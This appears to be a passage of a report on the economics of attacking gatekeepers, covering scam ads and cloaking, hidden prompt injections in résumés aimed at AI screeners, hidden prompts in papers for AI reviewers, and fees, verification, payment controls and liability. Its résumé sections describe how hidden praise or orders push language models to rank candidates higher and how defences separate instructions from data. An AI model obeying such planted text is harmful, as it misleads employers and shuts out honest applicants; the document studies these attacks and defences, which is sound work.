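Mass spammers probably have little to gain from prompt injection, because AI is an expensive way to read their messages. Epoch AI calculated a cost of 0.04 cents per science question. At that price, checking a million emails would cost $400, about 50 times what Storm earned from sending that many. Classifying an email should cost less than answering a PhD-level question, but an email service still has good reason to use cheaper filters first and save AI for doubtful cases. Most spam would then never reach a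 model that could follow its instructions. The injection could also make the message easier to block, since a simple filter can search for hidden text and stock phrases.

A criminal who writes to one company's finance department can send a few carefully chosen messages that look ordinary enough to get past the simple filters, and a single payment could be worth thousands of dollars. If injections become common in email, they will probably do so first in targeted fraud. Such messages reach few people and never appear on a public web page, so the searches that found the other injections would miss them.

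### Ads that needed no disguise

Scam ads that have already passed review are better evidence of how much sophistication attackers need. Researchers at New York University and Radboud University built a tool, AdLens, to find them in Google's public archive of ads. Antipov (2026) reports in *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов* that they collected 188,834 ads for software, phone utilities and computer equipment, or 112,761 after removing ads with duplicate text. One AI model ranked the ads by their similarity to known scams, two others judged the suspicious ones, and a fourth settled disagreements.

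AdLens flagged about 3.4% of the ads:

| Type of ad | Ads flagged | Views in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| False promises | 3,346 | About 89.9 million |
| Disguised purpose or advertiser | 258 | No total given |
| Invented threats ("scareware") | 238 | Over 16 million |

Many of these ads were plainly dishonest. One claimed, "Your phone has been severely damaged by 33 types of viruses." Others promised to find anyone's location from a phone number. The most viewed ad with a false promise had run for more than two years and received 14.5 million views, according to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported*.

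The gatekeeper's AI doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. Three of the four models in AdLens came from Google's own Gemma and EmbeddingGemma families, which anyone can download. Judging the ads with the models took under 12 hours on a processor that rents for $1.57 an hour, or less than $19. A virtual machine cost another $96.

Google may have applied different rules from the researchers. The researchers reported more than 20 ads, and Google decided that most of them broke no policy, much as Meta's staff did with most of the scams that police in Singapore reported to them. Google may also have approved some ads before its models improved and never checked them again. Or it may recognise such ads and accept them, as Meta did with advertisers below its ban threshold. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but under any of them the advertisers had no reason to develop more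 sophisticated methods.

AdLens doesn't measure the gatekeeper's pass rate, since the archive leaves out the ads Google rejected. Google says it caught over 99% of rule-breaking ads before anyone saw them, a figure the Associated Press (2026) also reported. Even if that is right, 1% of the 8.3 billion ads Google blocked or removed would be 83 million. The sample also covers only ads that ran in Europe, and the tool works poorly on ads without text.

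Advertisers of fake cures have relied on volume rather than skill. Research published by the Social Science Research Council started from 390 products whose sellers made unfounded medical claims, such as curing diabetes. It found 350,549 Facebook ads for them between 2023 and 2026, or about 900 per product, with a total reach in the EU of almost 878 million. Each version of an ad used to take some work to make, but Google says scammers now use generative AI to create deceptive ads "at scale". One effect of cheap AI may therefore be more attacks of the same kind.

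### Cloaking and the page nobody reviewed

Some old scams need help to get past review. Google announced in August 2018 that it would restrict ads for third-party technical support, a common cover for fraud. Eight years later, scammers placed Google ads on at least 284 legitimate websites. The ads led to a fake security warning with a phone number to call. Novaknown's *Scammers Used Google Ads on at Least 284 Sites* (2026) reports that Netskope, a security company, saw people click on them at 619 customer organisations in about two weeks. The scammers installed no malware. They only had to frighten people into calling the number, according to TechSpot's *Fake "locked computer" alerts in Google Ads are tricking users* (2026).

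Neither account explains how these ads passed review, but cloaking is one way to do so. Google's *A new way we're helping others track frauds and scams online* describes scammers who show its reviewers a harmless page and send everyone else to a fake virus warning or an imitation of a well-known site. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* still listed cloaked ads among scammers' tactics in November 2025.

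Attackers can buy cloaking instead of developing it themselves. *1Campaign* (Kelley, 2026) describes a full-service platform that helps customers get past Google's ad screening and keep phishing pages online for longer. The spam view predicts this kind of specialist supplier. Attackers who use one can run sophisticated attacks without much skill of their own.

Cloaking has a big advantage over prompt injection, because it can work on any reviewer, human or AI. Suppose an approved scam ad earns $100, and cloaking hides the scam from the gatekeeper 60% of the time. When it fails, the AI judges the real page as usual:

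| Scams approved without cloaking | Scams approved with cloaking | Most a scammer should pay for cloaking, per ad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | $30 |
| 5% | 62% | $57 |
| 1% | 60.4% | $59.40 |

If cloaking costs $40 per ad, scammers won't buy it while the gatekeeper approves half of their undisguised ads, but they will once the gatekeeper approves only 5%. So better AI can make attacks more sophisticated, as the Dalvi model of spam filtering would predict. Reducing the approval rate for undisguised ads from 5% to 1% then stops four-fifths of the undisguised scams that still got through, but hardly any of the cloaked ones.

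Browsers can still warn people who reach the scam page, but they often don't. *ReDence* (2026), which presents a system for detecting scam websites, checked the sites the system identified against Google Safe Browsing, which protects users of Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Safe Browsing detected only 16.3% of them, even with Chrome's enhanced protection switched on. Malwarebytes Browser Guard detected 16.0%. Safe Browsing may do better on scams that ReDence doesn't look for, so 16.3% isn't its success rate for the whole web.

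A company can counter cloaking by revisiting pages after approval, disguised as an ordinary customer. It can also use reports from the public, because a cloaked page has to show its real content to the people it is meant to deceive. One report can expose a whole campaign if the company looks for related ads. The AdLens researchers found 42 ads that led to a single web domain connected with known malware. When they reported one of the ads, Google removed it but left the other 41 running.

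## Does a trick keep paying once many people use it? Evidence from résumés

A cloaked ad can succeed even if other scammers use the same cloaking service. But job applicants compete for a limited number of interviews, so a trick that puts one résumé at the top of the list can't do the same for everyone. Hidden text is the best-documented trick of this kind. Job seekers were the only group Kaspersky found actively using prompt injection in 2024, and companies that process résumés can count the attempts.

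### Two hundred thousand résumés

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough count of résumés containing text that software can read but a person looking at the page can't see. It covers 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company, with names and contact details removed. Of these, 83,277 came from hireEZ's tool for matching applicants to jobs and date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from applicant tracking systems, which employers use to store and sort applications, and date from July 2019 to December 2025.

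The researchers' main detector works in two steps. Simple rules first flag text that is tiny, nearly the same colour as the background, or otherwise almost invisible. An AI model, GPT-5, then judges whether somebody hid the text to influence screening or it is harmless, such as part of a watermark. A second detector gives the model an image of each page and the text extracted from the file, and the model looks for words in the text that are missing from the image.

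Both detectors processed 62,029 of the résumés, and the researchers checked some of the results by hand:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Based on these checks, an estimated 86.1% of the main detector's flags were correct, compared with 92.7% of the second detector's. The researchers used the main detector for the full count because it was much cheaper. Checking every résumé would cost about $20 with the main detector (about a hundredth of a cent each) and $2,680 with the second (1.34 cents each).

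The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the matching set and 0.91% in the other. Zhang and colleagues call this a lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases, but it also raises false alarms. At 86.1% precision, about 280 of the flags would be wrong, which would bring the rate down to 0.9%. The number of missed cases is much less certain. Finding no missed cases in 100 résumés is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3%, which would mean more than 1,800 missed cases among 61,151 résumés. The true share in that sample could therefore be from about 1.2% to 4%.

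### Hidden keywords are far more common than hidden orders

Hidden text can work in two ways. An instruction injection tells the model what to do, such as recommend the applicant. A data injection supplies facts, such as a list of skills, a certificate or requirements copied from the job posting. Data injections accounted for 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching set and 95.7% in the other. That leaves about 140 résumés with hidden instructions, or one in 1,400 of all résumés.

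Zhang and colleagues suggest that data injection is more reliable. Screening software often sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education before comparing it with the job. This sorting may discard a hidden instruction, but it puts a hidden skill in the skills field with the real ones. Hidden keywords can also fool older software that only counts words. Fortune (2024) noted that the trick has been around for years, and applicants in the hireEZ data were already using it in 2019.

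None of the injections appeared to come from automated optimisation, in which a program adjusts the wording until a model gives the desired answer. About 60% of the hidden orders combined several well-known techniques, as the scam page with 24 injections did. However, optimised text often looks like gibberish, so the detector could have misclassified some of it as a file-conversion error.

Some of the people behind these résumés may not have been attackers. The researchers didn't check whether the hidden claims were true. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text. In *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), Max Leaming, who leads data science at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, says recruiters and résumé-sending services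 could also add it. He says they have "opportunity and motive", since recruiters earn money from successful applications.

The differences between applicants don't show a clear link between cheating and pay. Executives and entry-level applicants both cheated at above-average rates, while only about 0.8% of people with more than 20 years of experience cheated.

### The rate fell while the count rose

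In the longer dataset, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés contained hidden text in each half-year from late 2019 to 2023. The rate jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The rate in the matching set also fell, from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to 1.0% in late 2025.

The number of résumés with hidden text still grew in the matching set, the only one for which the researchers knew the total volume. Kingery says it rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. If the share with hidden text fell by a third over the same period, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold, so the increase came from hireEZ handling more résumés.

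Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024 and that fear of getting caught caused the later fall, but they tested neither explanation. The fall seems to conflict with *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, which reports that hidden prompts became much more common in 2025. Both findings could be right if applicants were hiding more orders and fewer keywords. Orders made up a larger share of the injections in the more recent dataset, but this is weak evidence because the two datasets cover different applicants.

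### Why estimates range from 1% to 41%

Other companies have published very different figures. Greenhouse, a hiring platform that handles about 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to the New York Times article reprinted by The Star. In Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), 41% of 1,200 US job seekers admitted to using hidden text to get past AI filters.

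| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| hireEZ data | Résumés with text hidden to influence screening | About 1% |
| Greenhouse platform | Résumés containing a trick | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup | Résumés with hidden text, among those scanned by AI | About 10% |
| Greenhouse survey | People who say they have used hidden text | 41% |

ManpowerGroup's 10% covers only the résumés scanned by its new AI system. Leaming told Dodds that the share with hidden text among all the company's résumés was probably a "single digit percentage". The company may also count hidden text that nobody meant as a trick. At hireEZ, the simple rules flagged about 2% of résumés, and the AI model dismissed roughly half of those. A looser definition could therefore double hireEZ's rate to about 2%, but not raise it to 10%. ManpowerGroup may also attract different applicants, or more of its applicants may use the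 same templates.

The survey figure is a share of people, while the other figures are shares of résumés. Someone who tried the trick once in a hundred applications would still answer yes. But if all job seekers applied equally often, the 41% who said yes would have to use the trick in only about one application in 40 for the résumé rate to be 1%. That is hard to believe, since many people send the same file to several employers. Some respondents probably counted visible keywords or AI-assisted editing as ways to get past a filter. *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’* (Paoli, 2025) reports a survey rate of 65% among job seekers in IT, whereas résumés from the technology industry had close to the average rate in hireEZ's data.

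In the same survey, only 22% of US hiring managers said they had caught an applicant hiding a prompt, which fits the lower estimates better. If 1% of résumés contained a hidden prompt, a manager who carefully checked 25 résumés would have a 22% chance of finding at least one. About 1% is therefore the best estimate of how many résumés contain deliberate manipulation. The survey is better evidence of how willing people are to try hidden text, since 52% of those who hadn't used it said they were considering it.

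### What the trick gains when few people use it

Zhang and colleagues chose not to test whether hidden text changed hiring decisions. Some applicants say it does. One recent graduate told The New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts. Chance alone would produce an improvement this large only about once in 200 times. But thousands of people have tried the trick, and reporters are more likely to hear from those with striking results. Differences in the jobs she applied for or the time of year could also explain the improvement.

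In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in which they asked an AI model to rank ten invented résumés against a real job posting for an IT support specialist. Some résumés contained an extra sentence that added no qualifications but either praised the candidate or ordered the model to place the candidate above all the others.

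In one test, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In another, five had ten years and five had five. The researchers repeated each test 100 times with a single altered résumé. The table shows how many places that résumé rose on average, with the share of trials in which it rose at all in brackets:

| Candidate | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, order | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, order |
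|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the others | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| More experienced half | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Less experienced half | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

Among ten equally matched candidates, the average starting rank is 5.5, so a candidate can gain at most 4.5 places on average. With DeepSeek, a single sentence of praise produced nearly that gain. GPT-4o-mini largely ignored praise but often followed instructions.

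Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality weaken the trick on average and that weaker candidates only occasionally overtake stronger ones, but this understates one of their results. If DeepSeek originally ranked the less experienced candidates in the bottom five places, their average position was eighth. An order raised them by 6.5 places, almost to the top. Five extra years of experience gave the other candidates little protection.

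Real screening software may be much harder to fool. Employers can use newer models than these two, and their software may score each résumé separately instead of ranking ten at once. A sentence of praise probably has more influence when a model ranks ten nearly identical résumés. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests on web pages, models followed only 1.6% of hidden instructions.

AI may be making that situation more common. Paddy Lambros, who runs an AI career-agent company, told Paoli that companies he had advised were receiving four to five times as many applications as a month earlier. Most of the résumés were nearly identical because AI tools had built them from the job description. If employers find it harder to tell applicants apart, a trick that adds no qualifications can have a larger effect.

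### What happens when everyone uses it

The advantage nearly disappeared as more candidates used the trick. When all ten candidates were equally qualified, DeepSeek's average gain and success rate fell steadily and approached zero once about 80% had added the sentence.

The gain from the trick shrinks as more candidates use it, largely because they compete for the same top places, and this can happen even if the model stays just as easy to fool. If k of the ten equal candidates use the trick and always take the top k places, each user gains an average of (10 − k)/2 places. That is 4.5 places with one user, 2.5 with five, 1 with eight and none with ten.

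Now suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for a job, the employer interviews 10, and the trick always ranks its users above everyone else:

| Applicants using the trick | Each user's chance of an interview | Each non-user's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 5 | 100% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 20% | 0% |
| 100 | 10% | – |

If five applicants use the trick, each is certain of an interview. If 50 use it, each has a 20% chance, and if all 100 do, each has a 10% chance, the same as if nobody had cheated. Yet anyone who stopped would rank below the other 99 and have no chance, so the trick can remain common after its advantage is gone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone does what is best individually and nobody ends up better off.

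If the applicants differed in quality, the employer might even be able to rank them accurately again once everyone used the trick, much as a lender can adjust for gaming when every borrower changes a score by the same amount. The trick does more damage when only some applicants use it, because it shuts out good applicants who didn't cheat.

### Adding a penalty

Catching some users may not stop people from using the trick. Suppose the employer detects and rejects half of the 100 users. Each user then has a 50% chance of being caught and, if not caught, a 20% chance of getting one of the 10 interviews, because only 50 users are left to compete for them. Each user's overall chance is still 10%. An honest applicant would still rank below those 50 users.

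A further penalty can change whether the trick is worth using. Suppose an interview is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and getting caught costs another $400, perhaps because a staffing company stops recommending that person for other jobs. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $200. When 50 people use the trick, each has a 20% chance of an interview, which is also worth $200. The number of users should settle at around 50, because more people join in when cheating is profitable and some give up when it loses money.

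At a penalty of $200 or less, everyone in this example would keep using the trick. At $1,000, not even the first person would start, because the trick's expected gain would be zero, compared with $100 for an honest application. A penalty between these amounts can limit the practice without ending it.

In practice, the penalty for hidden text varies by recruiter. Natalie Park, a recruiter at the e-commerce company Commercetools, finds it almost every week and rejects the applicants who use it. Fame Razak, a technology consultant, got five interview invitations within days of adding a hidden prompt, but at least one recruiter rejected him over it. Another recruiter, Louis Taylor, phoned the applicant instead and said some managers consider the trick "a stroke of genius".

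Recruiting consultant Mike Peditto told Dodds that a good applicant who hides text has probably lost an interview, while someone who knows their résumé isn't good enough has little to lose. This matches the earlier calculation for web pages, where an injection helped only submissions that would probably fail without it.

Crowding can't explain why the rate in hireEZ's data fell in 2025. If 1% of applicants use hidden text, a group of 100 contains one user. Even at ManpowerGroup's 10%, every user in the example would get an interview. If the trick worked as well on employers' systems as it did on DeepSeek, its use should have been growing quickly. The trick may work poorly in practice, or most applicants may be too honest, too cautious or too unfamiliar with it to try. Leaming says the chances of success were "okay" two years earlier but had become "incredibly slim", though a staffing company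 has an obvious reason to discourage its use.

### What defences achieve

General-purpose tools for detecting prompt injection do badly on résumés. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained confirmed hidden text. Two found only five and seven of the 100. The third found 87, but it also flagged nearly all the résumés without hidden text. Tools like these look for suspicious wording, and a hidden list of skills is worded like an ordinary one.

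*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested a defence on 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contained an injection. The defence removes text that a reader couldn't see, cleans up disguised characters and deletes recognisable instructions. It then puts the remaining text in a marked section of the prompt and tells the model to treat everything there as information about the candidate. The first three steps together let 12 of the 72 attacks succeed, while the final step alone stopped all 72.

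That perfect score follows from how Barach wrote the screener, a simple program designed to obey orders outside the marked section and ignore those inside it. Barach acknowledges that a real AI model would respect the boundary only some of the time. The test also left out PDFs, the format of the injected résumés in the hireEZ study.

Barach's detector results depend less on that assumption. The detector caught 68 of the 72 injections and flagged no honest résumés. The four it missed were reworded instructions in plain view. An applicant can reword an instruction to avoid a filter that looks for known phrases, but must then either hide it, which makes the file look suspicious, or leave it visible, where a recruiter can read it. Barach calls this the "concealment dilemma".

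Separating instructions from information doesn't stop most real cases, because a false skill inside the marked section still looks like a skill. Removing invisible text stops both kinds of injection. Barach's full defence takes less than a thousandth of a second per résumé, so processing time gives employers little reason to skip it. Applicants can still lie in visible text, but an interviewer can ask about the claim.

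Employers also have to decide what to do with the applicants they flag. If they automatically rejected everyone flagged by the main hireEZ detector, its precision implies that about 14 of every 100 people rejected would be innocent. Silently deleting the hidden text would spare those people, but dishonest applicants could then try the trick on every employer without risk, in case one doesn't check.

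### Research papers and AI reviewers

Researchers also compete for rank when a conference accepts a limited number of papers, and some have tried the same trick on AI reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) found 18 papers posted online with hidden instructions, ranging from a simple request for a positive review to a detailed framework for the evaluation. The true number is probably higher, because authors could remove the text before publication. Hidden text wouldn't need to ask for praise to catch reviewers who improperly use AI, though some have defended it as a trap for them. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised ratings, though some models resisted them much better than others. It also reports that rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers'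 scores by an average of 0.45 points. A search for hidden text can't detect such rewriting, which doesn't require any false statements. If every author did it and gained equally, they would all spend time on it without changing the ranking.

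## Can fees, identity checks, payment controls and liability make attacks unprofitable?

A gatekeeper can also discourage attacks without getting better at detecting them, by raising the cost per attempt (c), reducing the gain from a wrong approval (G) or increasing the penalty for getting caught (F). Governments can also change the gatekeeper's incentives by making it pay for its mistakes.

### Cost: the price of a new account

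Many platforms check new accounts by texting a code to a phone number. Dealers with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for customers who want accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the dealers' daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

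| Country of the phone number | Price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Suppose a scam ad earns $100 if approved, and the only cost of each attempt is a new account. At 8 cents per account, the attack is profitable if more than one ad in 1,250 gets through. At $4.93, about one in 20 must get through. Because the scammer needs another account after every ban, a higher price affects them more than an honest advertiser, who needs only one.

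High prices in Japan don't protect Japanese Facebook users, because a scammer can register an account in a cheaper country and use it anywhere. Verifying a Meta account costs an average of 8 cents worldwide. WhatsApp averages $1.02, perhaps because its accounts show a phone number, so anyone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. WhatsApp prices rose by an average of 15% in countries about to hold national elections, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook. A platform could make scammers pay the local price by requiring a phone number from a country where the ad will run, though honest exporters would have to get one too.

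At these prices, bans alone cost scammers little. Meta spokesperson Thomas Richards said the company had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the last year, according to Oman Observer's *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026). Phone verification for 16 million replacement accounts would cost about $1.3 million at 8 cents each, compared with the $7 billion a year that Meta's staff attributed to higher-risk scam ads.

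The phone check is only part of what a usable account costs. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If dealers don't refund failures, a 26-cent verification costs between 29 cents and $1.24. Accounts that a gatekeeper already trusts are much more expensive. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* found such Google Ads accounts on sale for £5 to €300. A scammer who pays €300 and earns €100 per approved ad must get more than three ads approved before the ban to make a profit. Checking an account's age and history therefore raises attackers' costs as well as helping the gatekeeper recognise them.

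### Cost: checking who the advertiser is

Reuters (2025) later found that anyone could buy most kinds of Meta ad using an account opened with an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. Meta didn't necessarily check these details, so banned advertisers could sign up again. Checking identity documents makes returning harder, because they then need another person's documents or cooperation.

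Meta's own tests in markets that required advertiser identity checks, including Taiwan and Singapore, found that scam ads fell immediately by as much as 29%, which is useful but leaves most of them. Meta's Andy Stone called verification "not a silver bullet". Google had verified more than 90% of its advertisers by 2025, yet it suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts that year. A scammer with genuine documents may pass verification and still run dishonest ads.

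Taiwan's government reports far larger falls after it tightened its rules, of 96% for investment scam ads and 94% for ads that impersonate someone. It was also scanning Meta's ads with its own AI system and had set up a website where the public could report them, so the falls can't be attributed to verification alone. The two sets of figures may also cover different ads.

A company that checks advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. Meta told Reuters that it turned the company down because its process took too long, regardless of cost. Meta's staff estimated that checking every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue in lost advertising, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. Some of that lost revenue would have come from scammers and some from honest businesses that failed or skipped the check.

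Meta has since promised that verified advertisers will bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March. It says the rest will come from low-risk businesses, "like your local ice cream shop". But 10% of its 2025 revenue is about $20 billion, more than the $16 billion its staff once attributed to all ads for scams and banned goods. Meta could therefore reach its target without verifying any scammers, so the benefit depends on how well it judges which businesses are low-risk. Verified advertisers also make up a smaller share of all advertisers than of revenue. Sezen Yeşil, Meta's public policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, said in November 2026 that 50% of advertisers were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026).

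### Gain: stopping the payment

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that sellers would find hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion links from three months of spam, identified the sellers of drugs, software and imitation luxury goods behind them, and placed more than 100 orders. The 76 payments they could trace went to 13 banks. Three of those banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, when the goods were weighted by the amount of spam advertising them.

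A seller could replace a web address for under $1 and rent a new server for as little as $30 a month, but opening an account to accept card payments took days or weeks. Sellers could instead use a middleman's account, but even that took at least five days to arrange, and the middleman held back some of the money in case of problems.

Companies whose products the sellers were copying soon put this to use. They made test purchases to identify a seller's account, then complained to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales networks for two years to see what happened. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then tried to buy from the same network again:

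| Result of the next purchase | After accounts closed without a complaint (185) | After accounts closed following a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually forced sellers to change banks, but these numbers provide little evidence that complaints put them out of business. Among software sellers, no further purchase succeeded after 6 of 16 complaints, compared with 8 of 44 closures without a complaint. Pharmacies were no more likely to stop after a complaint, with 4 of 32 stopping compared with 26 of 141 without one. With so few cases, chance could explain either difference.

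Messages from sellers suggest the software campaign did more than the table shows. One large software company had pursued every network and every new account the networks opened. By the end of 2011, a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the counterfeit software networks had closed. The campaign against pharmacies was less thorough, and pharmacies had more money to help them adapt. Some replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions to give brand owners less reason to complain. Others disguised their payments as purchases from grocery or cosmetics shops. The share of pharmacy payments carrying the wrong category rose from about 10% in 2010 to close to 70% by mid-2012.

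These defences reduce the pharmacies' sales. One network began asking new customers for photo ID to keep out undercover buyers, and one of its marketers said only about 10% of orders were going through. At that rate, a spammer needs to send ten times as many messages to earn the same commission as when every order goes through.

Many customers didn't follow sellers to other payment methods. Some software sellers tried Bitcoin and PayPal, by all accounts without success. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) found something similar in the leaked database of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. The service switched to Bitcoin after researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, and customers who had used regulated payments were unlikely to switch with it.

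But all these customers knew what they were buying and could give up when paying became a nuisance. An investment scammer can coach a victim through buying cryptocurrency, and a victim who expects a large profit may put up with the trouble. Payment controls should therefore work better against counterfeiters and fake shops than against investment scams.

A platform can also reduce scammers' gain by changing who sees their ads. According to Meta documents reported by Horwitz and Tham, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system selects ads to match their interests. If Meta stopped personalising ads it considered suspicious, scammers would have to pay to reach many more people who would never respond.

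### Penalty: giving attackers something to lose

The middlemen and banks that served high-risk sellers had a penalty ready. They commonly kept back 10% of a seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and could use it to pay refunds and fines. A pharmacy with sales of $2.4 million a month, the most that researchers estimated for any spam-advertised business, would have had up to $1.4 million at stake. Few other attackers risk anything comparable:

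| Who gets caught | What they lose | What it takes to try again |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser whose identity nobody checked | An account | Another account, perhaps for a few cents |
| Marketplace seller | The account and any sales money the marketplace still holds | A new account and more stock |
| Seller of counterfeit drugs or software | Money held by the bank, sometimes over $1 million | A new bank, after days or weeks |
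| Borrower using a real name | Access to credit | Years of repairing a credit record |
| Borrower using a synthetic identity | The credit history built for it | Another invented person |
| Job seeker | One application | Another employer |

A refundable deposit would give new advertisers something to lose. Suppose a scam ad earns $100, the gatekeeper approves 10% of attempts and each attempt costs $1. The scammer makes an average of $9 per attempt. Suppose the platform then takes a $20 deposit from each new advertiser and keeps the deposit if it catches a scam. The scammer loses the deposit nine times in ten, at an average cost of $18, so the $9 profit becomes a $9 loss. Any deposit above $10 would make this attack unprofitable.

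Honest newcomers must pay the $20 deposit too. If the platform returns it after three months and a small business borrows at 10% a year, the wait costs the business 50 cents. If the platform wrongly keeps 1% of honest deposits, that adds an average of 20 cents. A million honest newcomers would lose $700,000 in total and have $20 million tied up for three months.

In this example, the deposit prevents more loss than it causes only if scammers make up more than about 6.5% of newcomers. With one attempt each, scammers take an average of $10 from the public, so if they made up 1% of newcomers, they would take only about a seventh of what the deposit costs honest businesses. If 2% of honest newcomers also gave up rather than pay the deposit, and each missed out on $50 of profit, the break-even share would rise to about 14%.

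Meta may be well above either figure. According to Reuters, an internal analysis in 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Low-quality products aren't necessarily fraudulent, and Stone said Meta routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open. But even if scammers were only a small part of that 70%, there could still be enough of them to justify a deposit.

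The deposit has to be larger when each successful attack earns more. If the scam ad earned $1,000, the deposit would need to exceed $110, which might keep out many small businesses. Deposits also don't deter scammers who pay with a stolen card or take over an honest advertiser's account, because somebody else loses the money. As with Meta's surcharges, the platform should give forfeited deposits to victims so that it doesn't profit from false accusations.

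### Liability: making the gatekeeper pay

The threat of a large enough fine can quickly change a company's policy, even if regulators end up collecting little. Taiwan's regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, so leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. In 2025, Taiwan fined it only about $590,000, for four violations.

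A fine that size could also have hurt honest advertisers. In the earlier illustration of Meta's threshold, the fine would have made it most profitable to ban anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being a fraudster. But Taiwan fined Meta only for scams by *unverified* advertisers, so the company could verify advertisers instead of banning them on slight suspicion.

The best data on liability comes from the UK, which made payment firms liable instead of platforms. Banks are gatekeepers too, since they decide which payments to let through. Since October 2024, they have had to reimburse most people who are tricked by scammers into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the rules, says victims got back 88% of the money lost, or £316 million, in the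 first 18 months.

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to find out whether fraud had fallen as well. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim approves the payment. The evaluation found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the year after the rules began than in 2023, a drop equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month. The regulator's announcement, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, says the number fell *by* nearly 35,000, which looks like a misreading of the monthly total.

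The rules covered every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. It points out that firms with the worst records, which had the most to lose, improved the most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52–94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Liability should produce this pattern, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next anyway. Many of the firms interviewed did, however, say that the rules had caused or accelerated their investment in fraud controls.

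Frontier found no evidence for critics' fear that guaranteed refunds would make people careless, perhaps because only 24% of consumers knew about the rules. Payment firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which left an estimated net benefit of £17–29 million.

British platforms don't share the cost of refunds. Their duties on fraudulent ads under the Online Safety Act may not take effect until 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025). The government announced a new fraud strategy in March 2026, but critics told The Record that it placed no substantial obligations on the companies best able to stop scams.

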